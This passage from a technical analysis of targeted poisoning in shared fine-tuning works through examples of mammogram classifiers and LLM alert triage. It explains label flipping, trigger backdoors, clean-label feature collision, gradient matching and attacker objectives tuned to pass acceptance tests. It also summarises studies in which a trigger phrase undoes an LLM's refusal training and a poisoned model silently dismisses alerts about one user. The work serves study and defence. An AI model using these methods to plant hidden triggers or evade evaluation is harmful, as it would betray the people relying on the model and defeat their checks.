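Some inputs already receive the target label before any attack. Suppose the first hospital's test set contains 50 smooth-edged malignant masses, and the shared model labels 47 of them malignant and three benign. The attack success rate is then 6% before the partner has done anything. If the returned model labels all 50 benign, the attack success rate is 100%, but the target damage is 94 points. To avoid this problem, Xu and colleagues removed the 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and target label for which a clean model already gave the target label.

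Papers also measure an attack's success differently, so comparing two attacks requires checking which measure each paper uses. Zhao and Lao's 51.14 points measure how many trucks the network no longer recognises, whether it now labels them airplanes or something else. The 74 points in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment are likewise a rise in errors of any kind. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts an attack on a group as successful if at least a share r of the group receives the target label. With r = 0.5, an attack that misses half of the group still counts as a success.

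### Why overall accuracy misses the attack

Let p be the share of the owner's test set that belongs to the target set, and let a be the fraction of those images that the shared model classified correctly. Let d be the change in accuracy on all the other test images. If the attack succeeds completely and the target label is wrong for every image in the target set, then:

change in overall accuracy = −p·a + (1 − p)·d

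The attack can lower overall accuracy by at most p·a, however dangerous the errors are. Any improvement outside the target set is weighted by 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the target set is small.

In the running example, the first hospital tests models on 5,000 images. The shared model classifies 4,700 of them correctly, or 94.0%. The 50 smooth-edged malignant masses make up 1% of the set, so p = 0.01, and a = 47/50 = 0.94. The attack therefore costs 0.94 points. Suppose that the rest of the partner's training is honest and useful, and that the returned model gains 60 correct answers among the other 4,950 images. Then d is 60/4,950, or about 1.21 points, and the formula gives:

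−0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.0121 ≈ +0.0026

Counting the images gives the same answer. The returned model classifies 4,700 − 47 + 60 = 4,713 images correctly, so its accuracy is 94.26%. The first hospital sees accuracy rise slightly, although the classifier now misses every cancer of one kind. An honest partner would have returned a model that classified 4,760 images correctly, or 95.2%, but the hospital cannot know that.

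The rise of 0.26 points is also within ordinary chance variation. Another sample of test images of the same size would give a somewhat different accuracy, with a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the accuracy and n is the number of test images. With A = 0.94 and n = 5,000, the standard error is about 0.34 points. Without the 60 gains, accuracy would fall to 93.06%, a drop of nearly three standard errors. A careful owner might notice that drop, but forgetting in an honest fine-tuning could easily cause one of the same size.

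The attacker can use the same formula to work out how large the target set can be before overall accuracy falls. Accuracy stays level when p·a = (1 − p)·d, which gives p = d/(a + d). With the numbers above, p is about 1.27%, or 64 test images. A partner who improves the model more can hide a larger attack. This is a problem because an owner is most inclined to trust a partner whose model performs better.

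The standard error of 0.34 points, however, describes a comparison of two separate samples, so it makes the owner's position look worse than it is. The first hospital can run both models on the same 5,000 images and compare the answers image by image. Suppose the net gain of 60 consists of 100 images that the returned model newly gets right and 40 that it newly gets wrong. With the 47 lost cancers, the hospital would find 87 newly wrong images, more than half of them malignant masses with smooth outlines. A radiologist who looked through them might well see the pattern, which the totals of 4,700 and 4,713 don't show.

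The value of p is very different for the other kinds of target. A single patient's mammogram is usually not in the test set, and if it is, the attack makes one answer in 5,000 wrong, which lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that such attacks have no detectable effect on the distribution as a whole, and *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) also describes good overall accuracy as normal for targeted poisoning.

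An attack on a whole class is much harder to hide. Trucks make up about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so losing 51.14 points on trucks lowers overall accuracy by about 5.1 points. Changes in the other nine classes bring the total drop to roughly 5.5 points, which an owner would notice. Most of the other classes barely changed, as Zhao and Lao intended, and three improved. Accuracy rose most on airplanes, by 7.07 points, probably because the network now gave that label more often. The attack would be better hidden in a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, where losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

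An attacker who targets a subpopulation can choose p. Jagielski and colleagues divided the data into 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters and found little difference in how well the attack worked. But they note that attacking very large clusters can noticeably affect overall accuracy, while attacking very small ones limits what the attack achieves. With 400 clusters, some did not appear in the test set at all. Similarly, if the second hospital targets a rare type of tumour, the first hospital's test set might contain no examples of it. The classifier could then miss such tumours in future patients without making any more errors on the test set.

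Backdoors are the extreme case because a test set without triggered images has p = 0, so the formula reduces to d, the ordinary effect of the fine-tuning. Collecting more ordinary mammograms does not help, because they would not contain the attacker's added marks either. The owner would have to test the model on images with the right trigger, but it normally doesn't know what the trigger looks like. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as a certain style of scanner label, is riskier for the attacker because a few of the owner's test images may contain it.

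### When the damage spreads beyond the target set

The formula assumes that d depends only on honest fine-tuning, but poisoning can also lower accuracy on inputs the attacker wants to leave alone. According to Liu and colleagues, attacks without a clear target, such as random label flipping, conflict most with the classifier's main task. Their one-to-one attack on federated learning lowered accuracy on that task by less than 8.87%. A loss near that limit would be hard to explain to an owner who already had a good model.

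Zhao and Lao's comparison of three attacks shows how hard it is to damage one class without affecting the others. Flipping the labels of poisoned images from every class lowered accuracy on trucks by 18.42 points, but it also lowered accuracy on deer by 32.65 points and average accuracy over the ten classes by about 15. Flipping only the labels of trucks lowered average accuracy by just 0.3 points, but accuracy on trucks fell by only 8.01. Their own method lowered accuracy on trucks far more than either kind of flipping. It also changed the images themselves, and it included correctly labelled examples of the other nine classes because training on images from one class alone tends to disturb the rest.

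These results come from a low learning rate and a small fine-tuning set, so they do not show that label flipping is always weak. Jagielski and colleagues got much larger effects from plain label flipping by targeting clusters instead of whole classes. They explain that the attacker must choose a group that the network can separate from the rest of the data. If the network represents smooth-edged malignant masses much like other malignant masses, relabelling them will cause errors on the others too.

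Even attacks on well-separated groups caused some collateral damage in the experiments. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, attacks on the five worst-hit clusters raised the error rate elsewhere by 1.3 points on average. Each cluster contained roughly 1% of the images, so an average target damage of 62 points lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points, about half as much as the accidental errors did. Some of the accidental errors may reflect ordinary variation between two training runs.

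Collateral damage was a larger problem for the network that classifies faces. It was 0.3 points when the experimenters trained only the last layer and 2.9 points when they fine-tuned all the layers, which also made the attack on the target groups much stronger. A loss of 2.9 points is about twelve times the standard error for that test set, so an owner who compared the two accuracies would certainly notice it. But a dishonest partner whose own images are similar enough to the owner's would notice it too, and could adjust the training until the loss disappeared.

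### Which measurements would show the damage?

An owner can learn more from the same test set by measuring accuracy separately for each group of images. Suppose that 1,000 of the first hospital's 5,000 test images show malignant masses, and that 15 of the 60 gains from honest fine-tuning are among them. The results would look like this:

| Group | Images | Correct with shared model | Correct with returned model |
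|---|---|---|---|
| All masses | 5,000 | 4,700 (94.0%) | 4,713 (94.3%) |
| Benign masses | 4,000 | 3,780 (94.5%) | 3,825 (95.6%) |
| Malignant masses | 1,000 | 920 (92.0%) | 888 (88.8%) |
| Malignant masses with smooth outlines | 50 | 47 (94.0%) | 0 (0%) |

Accuracy on malignant masses, which doctors call sensitivity, falls by 3.2 points. The standard error for a group of that size is about 0.86 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. A partner whose images contain few cancers could still have caused it accidentally by shifting the model towards "benign". The result in the last row is much harder to explain as an accident.

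The owner of a classifier with many classes can use a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gives each label to images of each true class. The attack on trucks would appear as a large count of trucks that the model labels "airplane". An attack on one type of truck would produce a smaller count, which might be easy to overlook if the shared model already confused some trucks with airplanes.

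The owner could fill in the last row of the hospital's table only if it had recorded the outline of each mass. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse and carefully annotated validation set to identify subpopulation attacks, but note that the owner would need to know which groups an attacker might choose. An attacker who groups images by a network's hidden-layer outputs doesn't need names for the groups. The chosen images might be spread over several of the owner's categories, so each category would lose only a little accuracy.

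Using more categories does not always help, either. If the owner divides its test set into 100 groups and investigates every drop that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, it should expect about five false alarms even if the returned model is no worse in any group. Honest fine-tuning will also cause real losses in some groups. If a hospital has only three test images of a rare tumour and the model goes from getting all three right to getting none right, the cause may be sabotage or forgetting, and the hospital would need more images of that tumour to tell which.

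## How does fine-tuning on poisoned data bias the model on chosen inputs?

Fine-tuning moves a model's predictions towards whatever labels the partner supplies, so a dishonest partner can plant a bias with suitable examples alone. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three approaches. In label modification, the partner gives an image a false label. In data modification, it also adds a trigger to the image. In input modification, it alters the image so slightly that its correct label still looks right. The same formula explains why all three work and gives a rough estimate of how many poisoned examples the partner needs.

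### How strongly one example pulls on the model

The last layer of a classifier does not receive the image itself. It receives the values from the layer before it, which researchers call the image's features. Write h for this list of numbers. For each class k, the last layer has a list of weights w_k of the same length. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products to get a score, z_k = w_k · h. (Most networks also add a constant to each score, which makes little difference here.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

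p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The usual loss for a classifier is also known as cross-entropy. If c is the labelled class, then:

L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σ_j e^(z_j)

When the score z_k rises a little, the last term rises at the rate p_k. The first term changes only if k is the labelled class, and then it falls at the rate 1. Write y_k = 1 for the labelled class and y_k = 0 for the others, and the loss changes at the rate p_k − y_k. Each weight affects the score in proportion to its feature, so the gradient for the weights of class k is:

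∇L = (p_k − y_k) h

The gradient for an example is the difference between the predicted probability and the label, multiplied by the example's features. The difference determines how much the example changes the weights, and the features determine which weights change.

Suppose a smooth-edged mass is malignant, and the first hospital's shared model is 95% sure of it. If the second hospital labels the image correctly, the difference for "malignant" is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the example hardly changes the model. If it flips the label to "benign", the difference is 0.95 − 0 = 0.95, so the example pulls 19 times as strongly in the opposite direction. Ten flipped images therefore balance 190 correctly labelled images with the same features, since 10 × 0.95 and 190 × 0.05 are both 9.5. This ratio grows with the shared model's confidence, reaching 99 to 1 at 99%.

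But these ratios hold only for the first step. As the predicted probability falls, the flipped images pull less and the correct ones pull more, until both pull equally. For n_f flipped and n_c correctly labelled images with identical features, that happens when n_f · p = n_c · (1 − p), which gives:

p = n_c / (n_c + n_f)

With 10 flipped images and 190 correct ones, p is 0.95, which is where the model started. The flipped images would keep the model from growing more confident, but they would not change any diagnosis. To push p below 0.5, the partner needs more flipped images than correct ones among those with the same features. An outsider who supplies 2% of the data could do this only for a rare kind of mass. A dishonest partner can flip the label on every smooth-edged malignant mass it has, or leave out the correctly labeled ones, so that no correct images with those features offset the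 flipped ones.

### Why similar images follow a flipped example

Few images have exactly the same features, so it matters how a flipped example changes the prediction for a different image. Write m for the malignant score minus the benign score, p for the predicted probability of "malignant", and h_f for the features of the flipped image. A gradient step with learning rate η moves the malignant weights by −ηp h_f and the benign weights by +ηp h_f. For another image with features h, the change is:

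Δm = −2ηp (h_f · h)

The product h_f · h is large when the two images have the same features, and zero when they have none in common.

Suppose the last layer receives only three features (density, smooth outline and ragged outline) and the shared model relies entirely on density to recognise cancer. All three masses in the table are malignant, and the model gives each a 95% probability of cancer. The partner takes five gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1, using only the first image, labelled "benign".

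| Image | Density, smooth, ragged | h_f · h | Probability of "malignant" before | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth mass with the flipped label | 1, 2, 0 | 5 | 95% | 34% |
| Smooth mass outside the training data | 1, 1.8, 0.1 | 4.6 | 95% | 41% |
| Ragged mass outside the training data | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 95% | 90% |

The model now classifies the second mass as benign, although the partner never trained on it. The ragged mass shares only its density with the flipped image, so its predicted probability of cancer barely falls. If the partner also trains on correctly labeled ragged masses, that training raises the weight on density again and can prevent even this small drop. The lasting change is in the weight on a smooth outline, which the model now uses as evidence against cancer.

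When the partner trains every layer, the features change as well, but a small step on one example still helps or harms the prediction for another according to how well their gradients line up across all the weights. However, large networks can memorise odd examples, which, as Zhao and colleagues point out, lets them absorb poisoned samples with little loss on ordinary ones. Because of this memorisation, a network may also learn the false labels of a few particular images without extending them to similar ones. A partner can check for this by testing the finished model on smooth-edged masses that it kept out of training.

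In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that consist of a single linear layer. They counted the labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and also misclassifies one chosen input. In a collection of handwritten digits, they found a "0" that could become a "4" after changes to two of the thousands of training labels, both belonging to other zeros. Across the 15 public datasets they tested, the average number of changes needed could be as low as 3% of the labels.

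Their result applies most directly to a partner who trains only the last layer, which is a linear classifier on fixed features. It shows that a suitable classifier exists, but ordinary training might settle on a different one. They also prove that deciding whether an attack needs fewer than a given number of changes is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset. This does little to protect the owner, because a partner who can flip any number of labels doesn't need to find the minimum.

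The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the target. Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on this number for each combination of image and wrong label, and they can calculate it from the clean model's weights without running an attack. The partner receives those weights, so it could look for the targets that need the fewest poisoned examples before changing any data.

### Label flipping on digits and traffic signs

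*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) reports an early test of label flipping on deep networks. The researchers divided the training images among 30 users, some of them malicious, who trained a shared network by sending noisy gradients to a server. Each malicious user took its images of one digit, such as 1, copied them until they filled its quota of 2,000 training images, and labelled them all as another digit, such as 3. The researchers tried this for every pair of digits, then for two pairs among 43 classes of German traffic signs, relabelling bicycle crossings as wild animal crossings and 20 km/h limits as 80 km/h limits.

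| Malicious users | Average success, digits | Average accuracy loss, digits | Success, bicycle to wild animal | Success, 20 to 80 km/h | Accuracy loss, the two sign attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 9 points | 31% | 26% | 2 and 2 points |
| 20% | 91% | 16 points | 18% | 17% | 3 and 6 points |
| 30% | 96% | 24 points | 79% | 61% | 9 and 10 points |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 99% with 10% of the data poisoned. Other writers often repeat this figure, but it is a best case. With 10% of users malicious, success ranged from 3% for relabelling 4 as 0 to well over 90% for the easiest pairs. The sign attacks did worse with 20% of users malicious than with 10%, which suggests that chance played a large part, since the test had only two pairs.

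Shen and colleagues also looked for the gradients that differed most between honest and malicious users, and found all of them in the final layer. This fits the formula, because a false label affects the weights there first.

These attacks would be hard to hide from an owner. The clean digit network had an accuracy of 86%, so an average loss of 9 points is large. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) makes the same criticism, that a validation set would reveal the poor performance. The malicious users also relied on honest users who kept training the network on all the other digits. A share-and-return partner has no such help, so federated clients are closer to the users in this experiment than a partner is. A partner who fine-tuned on 2,000 copies of relabelled 1s alone would probably return a network that classified every digit as a 3. To avoid this, it would have to supply correct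 examples of the other digits itself, which it can do if its own data are varied enough.

### Adding a trigger and changing the label

To plant a backdoor, the attacker can keep the clean training images and add copies of some of them, each with a mark and a new label. If the network classified the originals correctly but ignored the mark, it would get every copy wrong according to the new labels.

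The gradient formula shows what the model learns instead. Suppose that malignant masses have a density feature of 1, and that a small mark in the corner adds a trigger feature of 1, which is 0 in all clean images. The shared model's malignant score exceeds its benign score by 3 times the density, so it gives a malignant mass a 95% probability of being malignant. Fine-tuning on the marked copies, which are labeled "benign", lowers the weights on both features. The clean malignant images raise the density weight again, but they don't affect the trigger weight because they don't contain the mark. Training might end with a weight difference between the malignant and benign scores of 3 for density and −6 for the trigger. A clean malignant mass then still has a score difference of 3 and a probability of 95%, while the same mass with the mark has a score difference of 3 − 6 = −3 and a probability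 of 5%.

In Gu and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker is a firm that trains a network for a customer. They began with handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They ran 90 attacks, covering every pair of digits, and in each one the network failed to give the target label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. The error rate on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 points and sometimes fell slightly. In a harder version, the network had to label every triggered digit as the next one, such as a 1 as a 2. This succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.

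They then trained detectors on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, with stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The poisoned detectors labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the unpoisoned detector and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and an owner who checked each class would notice the drop. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

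In the digit network, some filters in the first layer appeared to recognise only the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but some neurons in its last convolutional layer (which supplies features to the classifying layers) were active only when a sticker was present. These neurons correspond to the trigger feature in the example above.

In the transfer-learning test, the attacker acted first, publishing a poisoned network for American signs. An honest user then adapted it to Swedish signs by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the three classifying layers from scratch on clean images. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one adapted from an honest American network. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the honest one scored 70.2% on the same images. The trigger thus did much less harm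 than before, probably because the new classifying layers had never been trained on it. Multiplying the weights into the trigger neurons by 20 cut accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but that is a direct edit of the weights, and it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

A partner in the share-and-return loop avoids this weakening if the owner uses the returned model unchanged. However, the attackers in the first experiments had all the training data, so they could preserve accuracy using the same images that had produced it. They could also put a sticker on any road sign. The second hospital has neither the first hospital's training images nor access to its later X-rays.

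### Feature collision, where the labels stay correct

An outsider who donates images for radiologists to label cannot give them false labels. However, the last layer is trained only on each image's features and label. An image that looks benign to a radiologist but has the features of a particular malignant mass would therefore affect the last layer as if that mass had been labelled benign.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to make such images. The attacker chooses a target image x_t, which the model should later misclassify, and a base image x_b from the class of the target label. The attacker then looks for the image x that minimises:

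‖h(x) − h(x_t)‖² + β ‖x − x_b‖²

The first term measures how far the features of x are from those of the target, and the second measures how far its pixels are from those of the base image. β sets the balance between them. The method starts with the base image and alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's and moving the pixels part of the way back towards the base image. If the result is a benign mammogram with hardly visible changes, a careful radiologist will correctly label it benign.

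When the victim trains on this image, the last layer receives the features of a malignant mass with the label "benign". The model assigns such features a high probability of cancer, so the example pulls on the boundary between the two classes with a strength of about 0.95, like an ordinary flipped label. The boundary rotates until the poisoned image is on the benign side. The target image has almost the same features, so it ends up on that side too.

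Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that separated dogs from fish. They kept every layer fixed except the last, which they trained on 900 images of each class and one poisoned image. They did this 1,099 times, with a different target each time, and the attack always succeeded. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data.

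The success rate was perfect partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights to train and only 1,801 training images, so it could always fit every label, including that of the poisoned image. This would not be guaranteed if a partner trained the last layer on far more images than it has weights.

A single poisoned image failed when researchers retrained all the layers of a network already trained on CIFAR-10, trying to make it label one airplane as a frog. The training changed the earlier layers so that the poisoned frog again had the features of a frog, instead of rotating the decision boundary, and the airplane stayed where it was in feature space. To prevent this, the researchers overlaid the target image at 30% opacity on each poisoned image and used many different base images. About 50 such images made the network mistake a bird for a dog in roughly 60% of trials. Attacks on airplanes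 succeeded in 53% of cases with random targets and 70% with the airplanes that the network had been least sure of.

Of the classic experiments, this one most closely resembles a partner fine-tuning the whole model, because the network started with trained weights and the learning rate was low. But the fine-tuning data were ordinary CIFAR-10 images like those the network was first trained on, whereas the second hospital's images come from a different scanner. The attacker also needed the exact target image, which a partner doesn't have if the target is a future patient.

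### Matching gradients instead of features

Feature collision works best when the features stay fixed. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks that the victim trains from scratch, so the attacker doesn't know the starting weights. Their method aims for the right gradient instead of the right features. Let g_t be the gradient that the target image would produce if it had the wrong label, and let g_p be the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker makes small changes to the poisoned images to minimise:

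1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

This quantity is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Each step the victim takes to fit the poisoned images then also moves the network towards the wrong answer for the target, which never appears in the training data. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss for the wrong answer keeps falling as long as the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. In practice, they align the gradients for only one set of trained weights and rely on the alignment carrying over to other weights. They measured the alignment on one network and found that it stayed positive throughout training.

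On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, changing 0.05% of them made a newly trained network misclassify the target about 80% of the time. No pixel changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Preparing the poisoned images took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and the researchers estimated that the best earlier method would need more than 500 days. In a single test on Google's commercial training service, the wrong label came first in one of five runs and was in the top five in all five.

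The victim's training settings had a large effect. On CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded when the victim used the images unchanged, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly shifted and mirrored them, as is usual. The success rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker allowed for these changes in advance. A dishonest partner would avoid this problem because it chooses the settings itself. But the attack was designed for victims who train from scratch on the poisoned data, and an owner who adopts the returned weights does not do that.

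### Why fine-tuning needs fewer poisoned examples

The experiments above suggest that it is easier to poison fine-tuning than training from scratch. Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18 network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Their method succeeded 90% of the time. The feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time, although feature collision had worked with a single poisoned image when only the last layer was trainable.

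The gradient formula gives one reason that fine-tuning is easier to poison than training from scratch. A two-class network with random weights assigns each class a probability of about 0.5, so flipped and correct examples at first have gradients of about equal size, and the more numerous clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones. A trained network already classifies most clean examples correctly, so their gradients are small, and the few examples whose labels contradict its predictions dominate the early steps. The attacker can also look up the features in the shared model, whereas in training from scratch it has to guess what they will be. Fine-tuning usually uses less data too, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share. The outsider's 30 images are 2% of the partner's mammograms but would be only 0.15% of the owner's original 20,000.

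This advantage is limited because fine-tuning often uses a very low learning rate and stops early, so the model may not change enough to learn the false labels. Zhao and Lao found plain label flipping weak under such conditions. A dishonest partner can raise the learning rate or train for longer, at the risk of more forgetting, but an outsider has to accept the honest partner's settings.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and the same number of harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little when the clean data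 grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

The same pattern appeared in pre-training, where a model first learns from a large collection of text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of 600 million to 13 billion weights all learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

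When the attack uses a trigger, the poisoned share of the data matters little because clean examples that the model already handles well barely change its weights. Since none contains the trigger, they also don't change the weights that the attack needs. If the same holds for image classifiers, the second hospital would need about as many triggered images to poison a collection of 15,000 mammograms as one of 1,500. With ordinary label flipping, however, if the larger collection also contains ten times as many smooth-edged cancers with correct labels, these counteract the flipped ones, and the attacker needs about ten times as many flips to reach the same balance. The result of Souly and colleagues therefore doesn't imply that every kind of poisoning needs a constant number of examples.

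Souly and colleagues also found that putting many poisoned examples in each batch made the attack less efficient in tests on continued pre-training. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, however many examples it sees. If they are right, this would help a dishonest partner, who can train on the same few examples as many times as they like.

### A poisoned classifier for security alerts

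The experiment with the scenario most like the owner's also uses language models. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagine a team that protects the computers of some critical infrastructure and receives far more alerts than it can read. The team uses a language model to separate malicious alerts from benign ones, then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model with a better benchmark score. Somebody has trained that version to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

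To test this, Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, and kept a tenth for testing. Each alert had a user name and a short text, such as a report that a password-stealing program was running. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts about Alice and labelled them all benign. They added half of these to the training data to poison it and used the other half to test the attack. They used two models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and Qwen3 with four billion, and reduced the last layer of each to two possible answers, so the two-class formula above applies directly.

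| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the validation alerts | Alice's malicious alerts that the model called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned models were about 4.5 times as accurate as a model with no fine-tuning, but they missed all 100 test alerts about Alice. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a team judging the model by its benchmark score would have adopted it and created a complete blind spot.

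The accuracy figures deserve some suspicion, however, because the poisoned models may have called every alert benign. Since 85% of the original alerts were benign, a model that did this would score about 85% while missing all of Alice's alerts. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and the untrained Qwen3 scored 17.3%. These scores add up to 100% and match 91 and 19 correct answers out of 110, a tenth of the 1,100 alerts in the poisoned dataset. One would see the same scores if the untrained Qwen3 had called everything malicious and both poisoned models had called everything benign. The paper does not report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught, so it cannot rule this out. If this is what happened, the models were useless in general and did not have a hidden bias against Alice's alerts in particular.

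The results after training on clean data give some evidence that the attack works, at least for Llama. Llama learned the task well from clean data and missed only 20% of Alice's alerts, so the poisoned examples clearly made it worse on them. Qwen3 missed 71% even after clean training, so poisoning can explain much less of its error. Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts were simplified and all had the same structure, and recommend repeating the test on real data.

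A share-and-return partner can't count on the comparison that makes the poisoned models look good. The first hospital already has a trained classifier, so it would compare a returned model with something like the clean Llama's 96% and see a loss of more than 13 points. With Qwen3, the loss would be only 3.3 points, which is less than one standard error for a test set of 100 alerts, so the owner could easily attribute it to chance.

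## What can an attacker add by controlling the training or the weights?

A partner who poisons only the data has little control over side effects such as the Llama model's loss of accuracy, because the result depends on how ordinary training fits the false labels. With model poisoning, the partner also changes the training procedure or the weights. It can train the model to classify ordinary images correctly and misclassify the target set at the same time, check the result, and continue until the model does both. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) treats label flipping as a special case of model poisoning, since whoever controls the training can also run it normally on false labels.

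### The attacker's objective

Write D for the ordinary examples the partner has, with correct labels, and θ_s for the weights of the shared model. A partner who controls the training can look for the weights θ that minimise:

J(θ) = L_D(θ) + λ L_T(θ) + ρ ‖θ − θ_s‖²

L_D is the average loss on the ordinary examples. L_T is the average loss on examples from the target set, each given the target label. The last term is the sum of the squared differences between the new weights and the shared model's. λ and ρ set how much the second and third terms count.

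Bhagoji and colleagues published an objective of this form for federated learning, with a different third term. Because a server can compare its clients, their term measures how far the attacker's update is from the other clients' average update in the previous round. A partner in the share-and-return loop has no other clients to imitate, so the shared model is the natural reference. *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) penalises the distance from the original weights in this way. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) combines the first two terms into one loss on a mixture of ordinary and target examples, and adds a penalty for whatever the server would flag as abnormal.

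The first term helps the model pass the acceptance test and can make it better than the shared one, which gives the owner a reason to adopt it. The second term produces the errors the attacker wants. The third keeps the weights close to those of the shared model. The partner cannot measure the loss on the owner's images, but a model with nearly the same weights will usually give nearly the same answers on them.

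The terms conflict because they all act on the same weights. In a simpler version of the earlier toy classifier, one weight for density and one for smooth outline determine the malignant score minus the benign score. Both masses in the table are malignant and have a density of 1. The smooth-outline value is 2 for the smooth mass and 0 for the ragged mass.

| Model | Density weight | Smooth-outline weight | Distance from shared model | Probability of "malignant", smooth mass | Probability of "malignant", ragged mass |
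|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Smallest change that brings the smooth mass to 5% | 1.8 | −2.4 | 2.7 | 5% | 86% |
| Change to the smooth-outline weight alone | 3 | −3 | 3 | 5% | 95% |

The penalty favours the second row, but that change lowers the density weight, which the classifier needs to recognise ragged cancers. The loss on ordinary data favours the third row, which requires a slightly larger change. If ρ is very large, the smooth mass keeps its correct label and the attack fails. If λ is very large, the attack succeeds and the other two terms have little effect.

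Bhagoji and colleagues tested the terms in a federated experiment with ten clients, one of them malicious, using small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. The malicious client wanted the merged model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. With the target term alone, the merged model was highly confident in the wrong label after three rounds and still did well on other pictures. But the malicious client's own model was always at least 10 percentage points less accurate than the merged one. With all three terms, it came within 10 points in 10 of 15 rounds. With a further variant, it stayed close to the merged model's accuracy almost throughout.

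In the first version of this attack, the nine honest clients kept the merged model accurate. An owner in the share-and-return loop would instead receive the malicious client's own model, and would surely reject it. A partner therefore depends on the first term more than a federated client does. A tolerance of 10 points would also be far too large for an owner who already has a good classifier.

### Forgetting as the attacker's obstacle

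The first term covers only the partner's examples. If the second hospital trains on its 1,500 mammograms alone, the classifier may forget some of what it learned from the first hospital's 20,000. An honest partner can report the forgetting and let the owner decide whether to accept the model, but a dishonest one needs the owner to accept it. Suppose the attack on smooth-edged malignant masses succeeds completely and forgetting lowers accuracy on the other 4,950 test images by 2 points, or 99 images. The returned model then classifies 4,700 − 47 − 99 = 4,554 images correctly, so its accuracy falls from 94.0% to 91.1%. The first hospital would probably reject it, and about two thirds of the drop would come from forgetting.

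Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a network to label any picture with a certain pixel pattern as a bird. They needed 20,000 ordinary pictures, because with fewer the network overfitted and labeled most inputs as birds. When the target was a particular kind of car, 640 ordinary pictures were enough. This suggests that the narrower target is easier to isolate, but the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so the figures don't show how many mammograms a partner would need.

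They also argue that the attack of Bhagoji and colleagues, which magnifies the part of the update that serves the target, makes the merged model forget so much that the attacker has to take part in every round. They instead trained the malicious model at a lower learning rate. They also tried a continual-learning penalty that protects the weights that matter most for the old task, but it did not improve their results. Bhagoji and colleagues object that their critics' method fails until the merged model has nearly finished training. This objection matters little for a partner, since the owner sends out a model that is already trained.

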